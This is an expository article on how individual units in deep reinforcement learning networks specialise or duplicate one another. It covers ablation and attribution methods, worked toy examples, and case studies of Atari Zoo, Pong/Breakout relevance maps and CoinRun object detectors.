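# Functional specialisation and redundancy among units in one layer of deep reinforcement learning networks

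## What a layer's units are, and how specialisation and redundancy are tested

A deep reinforcement learning network is a neural network that learns by trial and error to play a game or control a machine. Each of its layers has tens to hundreds of units, which are small calculations that all work on the same input. Functional specialisation is a division of labour among those units in which, for instance, one comes to respond to enemies and another to coins. Redundancy, broadly, means that the layer has units it could do without. A layer can show both. Researchers have looked for them in agents that play Atari games, run through mazes, push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban and move robot arms. Their findings are relevant to how far people can understand such a network by studying it unit by unit.

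### From an observation to an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The goal of training is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with distant ones discounted. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) gives the usual formula, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

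The deep Q-network (DQN), an early and much-studied design for Atari games, has one output per possible action. Each output estimates the return that follows if the agent takes that action, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Many later agents have two kinds of output. The policy output gives a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. The value function outputs a single number, an estimate of the return from the current state.

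The network's layers lie between the screen and these outputs, and the early ones, which are convolutional, make up the encoder. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, say five by five. At every position of the image, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products, adds a constant and (in most designs) replaces a negative result with zero. The grid of results is a channel. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a channel that detects coins has high values wherever a coin appears. A layer with 32 filters has 32 channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all 32 as input.

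Dense layers usually follow. A neuron in a dense layer has one weight for every output of the layer before, and it produces one number:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the neuron's own weights, and b is a constant. The last hidden layer of the DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied has 512 such neurons. "Unit" means either a channel in a convolutional layer or a neuron in a dense one. The difference matters for interpretation because a channel still shows where on the screen something is, while a neuron has only a single number.

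### Why units start out interchangeable

The design of an ordinary layer doesn't assign any unit a role, such as detecting coins. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of four units therefore has 24 equivalent arrangements, and "unit 17" in one training run has no particular relation to unit 17 in the next. Some designs break this symmetry, including sparse networks, in which some connections are missing (*Beyond Structural Symmetries*, 2026).

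Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. For an incoming weight of a hidden unit, the gradient is the product of the input on that weight and the error signal that reaches the unit from the layer above. Two units in one layer have the same inputs, so if they also start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they get identical error signals and stay identical throughout training. If all the units in a 256-unit layer started this way, the layer would act as a single unit. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, includes a check on a 16-unit layer. With constant starting weights, the largest difference between the gradients of two units was 0.00. With random weights, it was between 0.09 and 0.21 across four software libraries.

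Units that start with identical incoming weights can still diverge during training. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) identifies two causes. Random outgoing weights send each unit a different error signal, and random operations during training, such as dropout (switching off a random set of units at each step), give the units different updates. Random initialisation therefore lets units diverge, but it does not guarantee that they end up with different functions, since two units that begin differently may both move towards the same useful signal.

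### Three claims about a unit

The sentence "this neuron detects enemies" combines three claims: the neuron responds more to enemies than to other things (selectivity), it responds to nothing else (exclusivity), and the agent's behaviour depends on it (causal role). Some of these claims can be true of a neuron when others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

Selectivity is the easiest to establish. It takes recorded activations and labels for what was on the screen. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), a study of image classifiers, uses the index

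selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its mean on all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on frames with enemies and 0.1 elsewhere scores 0.8. A neuron with a little information about every class scores low, so a low score does not make a unit uninformative.

Showing that a neuron responds to only one feature takes much more evidence than showing that it responds to that feature. The twenty frames that activate a neuron most may all show enemies even though the neuron also responds, less strongly, to the edge of a platform. Only a survey of the neuron's full range of activations, over varied observations, can support a claim of exclusivity, and even that survey misses features nobody thought to label. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are common and are called polysemantic.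 *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recounts that their prevalence has cast doubt on treating the single neuron as the basic object of study. An alternative is to study directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units.

Testing whether a unit has a causal role requires changing it and observing what the agent does. In image classifiers, a unit's selectivity can predict the result badly. The 2018 study of single directions removed units one at a time and found highly selective units no more important than the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, because selectivity predicts reasonably well how much a unit matters for particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that removing units cumulatively had suggested that selectivity helps,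 so redundancy among units may make the results of removing them one at a time hard to interpret.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), removing neurons selective for expressions of time lowered a language model's score on that role by 2.4 to 4.9 per cent, while removing those selective for location or manner had almost no effect. In a medium-sized model, removing the neurons selective for the agent of a sentence raised the score on agents by 14.4 per cent.

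A unit counts as specialised if it responds to one task element much more than to others and affects behaviour through that element. It need not respond only to that element, because hardly any unit could be shown to do so.

### The methods

Feature visualisation gives evidence of a unit's selectivity, meaning what it responds to. Researchers can run the agent, record the unit's activation and keep the frames that excite it most. They can also generate an optimised image by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. If two things always appear together in the game, real frames can't show which of them the unit responds to. Optimised images may not resemble anything the game displays.

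A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information, such as whether an enemy is present, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the information may be in one unit or spread across a hundred, and the agent may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time, and can rebuild the original activations from those features. Each feature can draw on many units, and features can share units, so the method suits layers full of polysemantic units. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that training a sparse autoencoder takes considerable computing power and that the result may not carry over once the original network has been substantially retuned or pruned.

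Attribution divides an output, such as the value estimate, into contributions from individual activations. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This measures a unit's contribution to the agent's estimates or actions, but it is calculated on the intact network and doesn't test what happens when something is changed.

Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero or another fixed value and measuring the change in behaviour. Mueller regards zero as unprincipled unless it is the unit's resting state. The average activation is a common substitute, but it can put units in a combined state they never normally take. For example, if the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their average is the circle's centre.

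Resampling replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on another input, so each new value is at least one that the unit really produces. A researcher can use it to remove the coin signal from a frame with a coin, or to add that signal to a frame without a coin.

### Four things called redundancy

Duplicate units carry the same information. In the simplest case, the activations of two neurons rise and fall together. In one maze-running reinforcement learning agent, for example, eleven channels track the same goal. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses a broader test, which counts a unit as redundant if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. This test also detects redundant units that don't duplicate any single other unit.

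Casper and colleagues use a small example to show that removing a duplicate neuron can change a network's output. Two identical neurons feed an output with weights 5.5 and −4.5, so together they act like one neuron with weight 1. Removing the first leaves an output of −4.5 times the shared activation, and removing the second leaves 5.5 times. Either change could wreck the agent's behaviour. One neuron could replace the pair, but only if its weight were changed to 1.

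Backup units maintain a function when other units that serve it are removed. Suppose a coin signal raises the value estimate by 10 through a main unit, and a backup can supply 8, but later layers pass on the backup's signal only when the main unit is silent. Removing the main unit lowers the estimate by 2, removing only the backup has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 10. The backup's contribution can therefore be seen only when the main unit is also removed. Mueller cites real cases from language models, including "backup heads", components that take over when the usual ones are removed.

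Unused units contribute little or nothing to the network's output. A dead unit always outputs zero, and a dormant unit has an average activation near zero relative to the rest of its layer. An active unit is also unused if its outgoing weights are zero. Whether a unit appears dead or dormant depends on the observations collected, since a unit that never activates on the first level of a game might activate on the fifth.

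The remaining sense is information spread thinly over many units. Suppose a coin shifts the average activation of each of 100 neurons by a fifth of the standard deviation of its random fluctuations. If coins appear half the time, a guess from one neuron is right about 54 per cent of the time. Averaging all 100 raises this to about 84 per cent if their fluctuations are independent. No neuron is a coin detector or a copy of another. Removing any one of them would lose little of the information, though removing all 100 would lose all of it. A probe on all 100 neurons would easily detect the information, but a search for selective units would miss it.

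These senses of redundancy need different measurements, because a single figure would not distinguish them. Casper and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in width and in how the random starting weights were drawn. With one way of drawing the weights, much of the extra width consisted of units that could be removed at random with little effect. Wider networks gained less of that robustness with the other method, but they developed units with more strongly correlated activations.

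### A worked example

Take a layer of four units. C1 and C2 are both 1 when a coin is on the screen and 0 otherwise. E is 1 when an enemy is on the screen. S is always 0, and nothing later in the network uses it. The rest of the network computes the value estimate as

V = 10 × min(1, C1 + C2) − 4 × E

The "min" makes the coin signal saturate, so one active coin detector brings it to its maximum and another adds nothing. On a frame with a coin and an enemy, V = 10 − 4 = 6. Setting units to zero gives the following results.

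| Units removed | Value estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | – |
| C1 | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 10 | +4 |
| S | 6 | 0 |
| C1 and C2 | −4 | −10 |
| C1 and E | 10 | +4 |
| C2 and E | 10 | +4 |
| C1 and S | 6 | 0 |
| C2 and S | 6 | 0 |
| E and S | 10 | +4 |

Removing units one at a time makes E look like the only unit that matters. Removing either coin detector, C1 or C2, has no effect, just like removing S, which has never fired. Yet removing C1 and C2 together produces the largest change in the table. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In an example that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Gradient attribution also misses the coin detectors. When both are on, a small change in either does not change V, so the gradient is zero and each is assigned a contribution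 of zero.

The result depends on the saturation. If the network computed V = 5 × C1 + 5 × C2 − 4 × E, the intact estimate would again be 6, but removing C1 would cut it to 1 and the test would work. Mueller concedes that effects in real networks are often additive in this way, and that in 2024 nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Additivity helps less with agents, because actions have thresholds. If the agent walks towards the coin whenever V is above zero, it still walks after C1 is removed, when V = 1, and stops only when both detectors are removed and V = −4. Measuring the value estimate would therefore reveal C1's effect, but counting the coins collected would not.

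The coin detectors can be found without trying every pair. Their activations are perfectly correlated, which marks them as duplicates before any intervention. Mueller also recommends injecting activations, not just removing them. On an empty frame, V is 0. Setting C1 to 1 raises V to 10, while setting S to 1 does not change it.

A more thorough approach averages a unit's effect over many combinations of removals. A unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change it makes to the estimate when units are added to the network one by one in random order. On the frame above, C1 and C2 get 5 each, E gets −4 and S gets 0, which add up to the intact network's estimate of 6.

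Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied this method to a network of 19 neurons that plays the Atari game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network, so it is not an example of deep reinforcement learning. It plays modestly, averaging 337 points against 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 alone had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Neuron 0 also had the highest Shapley value.

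The wiring explains the puzzle. Neuron 0 represents "no action", and one of the inputs raises its activation while its connection to itself suppresses it. The agent freezes when only the self-connection is cut, but plays normally when the input is cut as well. Even in a network small enough to draw on a page, one-at-a-time removal therefore gave a misleading picture of the most influential neuron.

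Fakhar and Hilgetag also measure how two elements interact by taking their joint contribution and subtracting what each contributes when the other is absent. A negative result indicates overlap. The result is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 for C1 and C2, and zero for C1 and E.

Removing every possible group of units takes too much computation. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and more larger groups than any computer could test. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orderings of units instead of testing every group. For larger networks, a practical option is to remove groups chosen using other evidence, such as all the channels that seem to track the same object.

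### Modules

A module is a group of units that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to other units, and that serve one function. Units in an ordinary layer have no direct connections to each other, so they can be connected only through the neighbouring layers. Two units are closely connected if they receive input from the same earlier units and send output to the same later ones.

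Specialised units need not form modules. The toy layer has detectors for coins and for enemies, but both kinds feed the same value estimate, and both may well take input from the same edge detectors in the previous layer. In that case, their connections would not divide them into separate groups. Researchers found object detectors concentrated in one layer of an agent for the platform game CoinRun, but this is little evidence about whether the detectors' connections fall into separate groups. Conversely, a group of neurons may serve one function together even if none of them is selective for anything a person could name.

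Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether wiring corresponds to function in image classifiers. They grouped units by the strength of their connections or by the correlation of their activations, split the groups by layer, and compared each with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Removing the groups did serious damage more often than expected by chance, though the typical group was not always more important than a random one. For many groups, a single optimised image could also excite the units unusually strongly, which suggests that they respond to related features. The groups were rarely tied to particular classes.

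Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to clustering units at all. They argue that the weights do the computing and that units are more like wires, which two functions can share while using separate weights. They define a module as the subset of weights that a given function needs. To find it, they freeze a trained network and learn which weights can be deleted without losing that function.

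One of their experiments shows why modules and redundancy have to be measured separately. They trained networks to add each of two pairs of numbers that arrived through different inputs, although one adding mechanism could have handled both pairs. When they deleted every weight a feedforward network needed for the first pair, its accuracy fell to 20 per cent on that pair but stayed at 94 per cent on the second. The network had learned addition twice, in two largely independent modules.

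## Atari agents: a filter that responds to submarines

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues mapped the joint activity of the last hidden layer of a Seaquest agent, but they did not interpret single units. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) does examine single units, and reports a channel whose activity followed the submarine around the screen. This is an early example of an apparently specialised unit in a deep reinforcement learning agent. The paper mainly introduces a public collection of trained agents and software for studying them, and uses the channel to demonstrate the software.

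### One network design, seven ways of training it

The collection, called the Atari Zoo, contains more than 1,100 agents, from at least three runs of each of seven training algorithms on each of 55 games. DQN and two of its descendants, Rainbow and Ape-X, learn to estimate the return of each action, while A2C and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. All five use gradients. The other two, an evolution strategy (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA), try random changes to the weights and build on the ones that score well.

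All the agents share the convolutional design of the original DQN. The input is the last four frames of the game, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers, with filters 8, 4 and 3 positions wide, lead to a dense layer. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of this design with 32, 64 and 64 channels in the convolutional layers and 512 neurons in the dense layer. The agents' output layers differ because each algorithm needs its own kind of output.

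### Finding the submarine channel

The Zoo's software produces videos that show the game next to the activations of every unit. In a video of an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest, the brightest channel in the third convolutional layer tracked the submarine's position. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), the team's account for a wider audience, mentions several third-layer channels that seemed to do this, but the team examined only one closely. The others may be duplicates, or they may respond to different aspects of the submarine, such as the direction it faces. Comparing their activations would have been a simple way to find out, but neither account does this.

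To check the one channel, Such and colleagues searched for the pieces of the image that excite it most. The search has four steps:

1. Let the trained agent play, and store its observations. The collection holds 2,500 time steps of play for each agent.
2. Feed each observation to the network and keep the chosen channel's grid of activations.
3. Find the highest value in each grid, note its position, and rank the observations by that value.
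4. For the top observations, cut out the part of the image from which the network computed the highest value.

An activation's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Its size depends on the size of the filters and on their strides, which are how far they move between positions. In the standard DQN design, the strides are 4, 2 and 1. A first-layer activation covers 8 by 8 pixels, and its neighbour covers a square 4 pixels further along. A second-layer filter spans four first-layer activations in each direction, so it covers a square with 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels on each side. Second-layer neighbours are 8 pixels apart, and a third-layer filter spans three of them in each direction, so it covers a square with 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels on each side.

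| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Grid of activations | Pixels covered | Pixels between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 | 8 × 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 × 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 36 × 36 | 8 |

For example, if a third-layer channel peaks in the fourth row and sixth column of its grid, the patch covers pixel rows 25 to 60 and columns 41 to 76.

The patches that excited the channel most contained the submarine, and Uber's account shows the top six. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each patch of 36 by 36 pixels covers 18 per cent of the screen and the patches overlap heavily. Of the 49 possible patches, 25 include the centre of the screen, so a patch picked at random would include a submarine there about half the time. The film is more convincing, because the activity moves with the submarine. The top six patches also don't show what excites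 the channel more weakly. Seaquest has enemy submarines too, and the channel might respond to those at half strength.

The Uber team then generated an image to excite the channel as much as possible, and the result was covered in blobs that resemble the submarine. When they fed this image back into the network, the channel was active across its whole grid. This adds little, because they had made the image to excite the channel. The resemblance is more informative, though it is a matter of judgement. The team concedes that each piece of evidence would be anecdotal alone, and relies on the pieces agreeing with each other.

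The evidence is consistent, but it all concerns what the channel responds to. Nobody set the channel to zero and watched the agent play, so its effect on behaviour is unknown. Removing one channel might not have been conclusive either, since several submarine channels could compensate for one another, like the two coin detectors in the worked example above. A fair test would remove the submarine channels both one by one and together.

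### Screen edges and blinking objects

First-layer channels are easier to interpret because each activation covers only 8 by 8 pixels and the weights apply directly to the image. In the gradient-trained agents, these weights sometimes resemble edge detectors, though Such and colleagues never found them as crisp as those in image classifiers. The weights on the newest frame tend to be larger than those on older frames.

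Some first-layer channels detect the edges of the screen. One channel in a Rainbow agent for Seaquest is always most active at the same place, and the paper suggests that later layers may use it as a landmark. This is plausible because a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere and has no other direct way to detect position.

Another first-layer channel in the same agent responds to blinking objects, which it can detect because the input contains four successive frames. The oxygen meter blinks when it is low, and the submarine can blink before its oxygen runs out, so one caption in the paper calls the channel an oxygen detector. The evidence supports only the claim that the channel responds to blinking, because blinking and low oxygen may always occur together in the stored frames.

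### Images made to excite a unit

A patch search can only return things that happen in play. Activation maximisation, the technique behind optimised images, builds an input instead. For these agents it starts from four frames of random noise and repeats the update

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

where x is the input, a is the activation of the chosen unit, ∂a/∂x is the gradient of that activation and η is a small step size. Left to itself, the procedure often ends in meaningless patterns. Such and colleagues therefore shifted the image by a few random pixels during the process, and for some images they added penalties that smooth it and push unneeded pixels to zero.

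The method gave similar results for the convolutional layers of DQN and Rainbow agents, with edge-like patterns in the first layer and small objects in the third. For Pong, the third-layer images from both agents had vertical lines and ball-like shapes. Some images could be interpreted only with the help of the patch search. For example, the image for one third-layer channel of the Seaquest Rainbow agent was hard to interpret, but the search showed that the channel responded most when the submarine was near the surface.

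Differences between the agents appeared closer to the output. For Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the paper shows images for the first three dense-layer neurons of each agent and singles out one Rainbow neuron that may respond to the lanes. For Seaquest, an image for one of Rainbow's output units seemed to show the submarine and the seabed, while the images for DQN's outputs showed nothing recognisable.

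This does not show that Rainbow has more interpretable units. A DQN output estimates the average return of an action, whereas Rainbow has many outputs per action, each giving the probability of a particular level of return. The Seaquest image maximised the probability of a very low return, which is a different target from a high or low average. The samples are also tiny, although they were chosen less selectively than the submarine channel, which the team picked because it stood out. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so taking "the first three neurons" is close to a random choice.

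Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had the same trouble with a DQN agent. Smoothing, blurring, shifting, rotating and cropping all failed to produce anything like a game frame, which they attribute to the agent's features being too simple to reconstruct one. *Understanding RL Vision* reports that optimised images also failed on a CoinRun agent. Rupprecht and colleagues instead trained a second network to generate game frames, using 10,000 frames of the agent's play, and searched only among the images this network can produce.

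The remedy, a generator trained on real frames, exposed a flaw in a Seaquest agent. When Rupprecht and colleagues looked for frames that maximise the estimated value of each action, many showed low oxygen, even for actions other than going up, the only sensible choice when oxygen is low. Test games then confirmed that the agent died mostly of suffocation. But they optimised the network's outputs, not its hidden units. For hidden units the generator would have a drawback, because it also reproduces coincidences in the real frames, such as the link between blinking and oxygen.

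### No submarine channel in the evolved agents

Such et al. found no submarine channel in the ES and GA agents, whose activations looked more distributed. This might suggest that gradient training, unlike evolution, produces specialised units.

The agents' behaviour could also explain the missing submarine channel. In Seaquest, all the ES and GA runs settled on the same poor strategy of diving to the bottom, staying there and shooting until the oxygen runs out. An agent that stays at one depth has less need to keep track of its submarine. The A2C agents could help to separate the two explanations, because they learned with gradients but settled on the same strategy. If they have a submarine channel, the training method is the likelier cause. The paper reports the missing channel only for ES and the GA.

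The description "more distributed" is also an impression from watching films. Such and colleagues did not measure how widely information about the submarine was spread or count the specialised units in any layer. The channel they describe is one of 64 in its layer, and the third layers of all the agents in the collection have more than 70,000 channels in total. The study makes it likely that a channel of this kind can arise in an Atari agent, but does not show how common these channels are.

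### Tracing dense neurons back to objects

Later researchers studied the dense layer, where neurons have no grid showing which part of the screen affects them. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards one layer at a time, dividing a number among the inputs that produced it until it reaches the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) had applied this method to whole Atari networks. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, relevance concentrated on the ball and later also on the tunnel that the agent was digging through the bricks.

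Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, made such maps for single neurons. They first divide the network's output among the neurons of the dense layer and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of it. Then they give one of these neurons a relevance of 1, give all the others 0, and pass the relevance down to the image. At each step, input i receives from unit j the share

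xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺

where x is an input's activation and w⁺ is its weight, with negative weights replaced by zero. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 4 and weights 3, 2 and −1. The first contributes 6 and the second 2, so they get shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The third gets nothing, although it lowers the neuron's activation by 4. These maps therefore show what excites a neuron and omit what suppresses it.

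Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf trained 50 A2C agents on each of three versions of Pong, two of which had a second ball. They counted an object as part of a neuron's map if its average relevance was more than a quarter of the most relevant object's. In all three versions, the relevant neurons commonly traced back to the balls alone, to the balls and the agent's paddle, or to the balls and the opponent's paddle. This looks like a division of labour within one dense layer, but the published figures add up results over neurons and frames. Because the maps depend on the frame, the same neuron could trace to the ball alone in one frame and to the ball and a paddle in the next.

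The 2025 study by Beylier and colleagues extends the method to four Atari games and four algorithms, and tests how changing the colour of parts of the screen affects Breakout agents. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20 per cent in agents trained with A2C and PPO, another policy-gradient method. Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely but did not harm the performance of the A2C and PPO agents. Changing the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of them.

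Such tests are rare. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that rested on maps of important pixels, and found further experimental evidence for only three. One claim they regard as untestable is Zahavy and colleagues' reading of a Seaquest map, which supposedly showed that the agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues also tested the popular idea that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. They moved the tunnel sideways, and the highlighted region did not move with it as the idea predicts. They used other kinds of map and a different agent, so this doesn't refute the Breakout maps of 2019, but it does show that a convincing map is weak evidence.

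The results also depend on the method. In the custom Pong games, three alternative methods assigned more than 60 per cent of the importance to the background, while relevance propagation assigned most of it to the objects. All of them did show that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on bricks.

The brick test shows that those agents depend on the appearance of the bricks. It doesn't show which neurons are responsible, because the 2025 study merges the maps of all the relevant neurons into one profile per agent. A hundred neurons that each depend slightly on the bricks could produce the same profile as a few that depend mainly on them. Neither study removed any neurons, but removing those most strongly linked to the bricks, and comparing the damage with that from removing an equal number of others, would help distinguish these cases.

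## CoinRun: object detectors concentrated in one layer

The Atari studies found units that seem to respond to particular objects, but nobody tested how the agent played without those units. Jacob Hilton and four colleagues ran this kind of test in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), with an agent for the platform game CoinRun. Most of the object detectors they could recognise were in one convolutional layer. When they edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the output of a buzzsaw detector, the agent lost to buzzsaws about 34 times as often. It still avoided many of them, so this detector was not the layer's only source of information about buzzsaws.

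### The game and the network

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, avoiding buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits. A program generates each level's layout at random, but the rules and the look of the objects stay much the same.

The agent has no memory and receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image at a time. Because a single image can't show movement, the game paints two small squares in the top left corner of the image, whose shades give the character's horizontal and vertical speed. In the square for horizontal speed, black means full speed to the left and white means full speed to the right. The character is always in the centre of the image.

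Five convolutional layers process the image, the first with 16 channels and the others with 32 each. Two dense layers follow, with 256 and 512 neurons, and the network then outputs one value estimate and a score for each of nine actions. The object detectors are in the third convolutional layer, named 2b in the study. The first layer's filters are 7 pixels wide, a pooling step then halves the grid's width and height, and the next two layers have filters 5 positions wide. Each activation in 2b therefore depends on a 24-by-24-pixel square, about a seventh of the image.

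Hilton and colleagues trained the network with PPO for about 2 billion time steps, and the trained agent fails about one level in 200. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value estimate is the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the correct estimate is about 90% of the bonus.

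### Dividing the value estimate among activations

The team used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to find which activations in layer 2b matter to the value estimate. Plain gradient attribution misses saturated signals, such as the two coin detectors in the worked example. Integrated gradients avoids this by gradually raising the whole layer from zero to its actual activations and averaging the gradient along the way.

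Let A(x) be the layer's activations on observation x, and let F be the calculation that the later layers perform on them, so that the value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ∇F is the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the activations, α runs from 0 (every activation at zero) to 1 (the real activations), and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In practice, the team averaged the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The exact attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the real estimate and the one the network gives when the whole layer is at zero. F(0) turned out to be of the same order as the average value estimate, which makes zero a reasonable starting point here.

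In the toy layer, V = 10 × min(1, C1 + C2) − 4 × E. On a frame with a coin and an enemy, C1 + C2 equals 2α, so the coin signal reaches its maximum at α = 0.5. The gradient for each coin detector is 10 up to that point and zero after it, which averages to 5. C1 and C2 therefore get 5 each, E gets −4 and S gets 0, which match the Shapley values. Removing C1 alone leaves the estimate unchanged, even though its attribution is 5. The method can find duplicate detectors that the plain gradient misses, but it doesn't show whether the network needs both.

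### From 32 channels to a few directions

Integrated gradients gives a number for every channel at every position in every frame, which is far too many to read. The team compressed them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns. They sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play and built a table M with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each of the 32 channels. The method then looks for two smaller tables with

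M ≈ WH

in which no entry of W or H is negative. Each row of H is a direction, meaning a list of 32 weights, one per channel. Each column of W shows how strongly one of those directions is present at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the team put their positive and negative parts in separate rows of M.

The directions came out nearly one-hot, with almost all the weight on a single channel, although the factorisation could have mixed all 32 channels in every direction. A direction such as (0.02, 0, 0.99, 0.01, …) is practically the third channel. This suggests that single channels do much of the detecting. If ten channels had shared the buzzsaw signal equally, one direction with ten sizeable weights would have described it more compactly than ten one-hot directions.

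Nearly one-hot directions are also some evidence against exact duplicates, since two channels that were always active together at the same position would tend to end up in one direction. They are weaker evidence against looser duplicates. Two channels that respond to opposite edges of the same buzzsaw would be active a few pixels apart, so their activity would fall in different rows of the table and could produce two separate directions. Excluding negative numbers also favours directions with many zeros, so the method itself may partly explain why the directions are nearly one-hot.

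### What the directions respond to

The team also factorised the activations themselves, and used the result to see what the layer responds to. For each of 16 directions, they collected the observations and positions with the strongest activation, cut out the patch of the image at that position and wrote a label by hand. The labels fall into these groups:

| What the patches show | Number of directions |
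|---|---|
| Left end of a platform | 2 |
| Right end of a platform | 2 |
| Left-facing wall (one short, one long) | 2 |
| Box (one for the left edge, one for the top left corner) | 2 |
| Step | 1 |
| Coin | 1 |
| Buzzsaw | 1 |
| Player or enemy moving right | 1 |
| Buzzsaw or platform | 1 |
| Speed squares or left edge of the screen | 1 |
| Top or right edge of the screen | 1 |
| Left end of a platform, or bottom or right of the screen (marked as uncertain) | 1 |

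This looks like a division of labour, with some overlap. Two directions have the label "left end of platform", and the one with an uncertain label may be a third. They could be duplicates or respond to platforms of different shapes.

Most of these directions describe terrain. Factorising attributions instead, into only four directions, gave buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. None of the 16 labels includes enemies moving left, although the agent has to avoid them. The two lists differ because attribution accounts for whether a response affects the value estimate, so a channel that is often active but barely affects that estimate drops out.

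The coin direction also responds to things other than coins. To check whether a direction's meaning depends on location, the team looked for the observation that activated the direction most strongly at each position in the image. In the top left corner, the coin direction responded strongly to a white speed square, which indicates that the player is moving right at full speed. It responded weakly in most of the left half of the image, because coins never appear there.

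One channel can carry both the coin signal and information about speed because it keeps a separate activation for every position. A high activation in the top left corner can't come from a coin, and later layers can apply different weights there. However, setting the whole channel to zero would remove both, and an experimenter could mistake the effect of losing one for the effect of losing the other.

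Labels based on extreme examples can also be wrong. Every top-scoring patch for the direction "buzzsaw or platform" contains a buzzsaw, but during play the direction is often active on platforms without one. Suppose a channel's activation is 1.0 at the end of any platform, and a nearby buzzsaw adds 0.1. The highest-scoring patches will all contain buzzsaws, even though the channel is almost entirely a platform detector. Patches from the middle of the channel's range would show the mistake.

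The detectors occasionally respond to the wrong things. The team found examples by searching the agent's play for moments that turned out much better or worse than the value estimate implied. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin detector. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the player's character, in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw detector. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's actions.

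### Why optimised images showed only clouds of colour

Images made to excite a unit worked only for the first layer. For deeper layers, they showed featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried larger random shifts, a penalty on extreme colours, a different optimisation target, and directions instead of single channels. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated characters and objects, and on input images with added noise. None of these changes noticeably improved the images.

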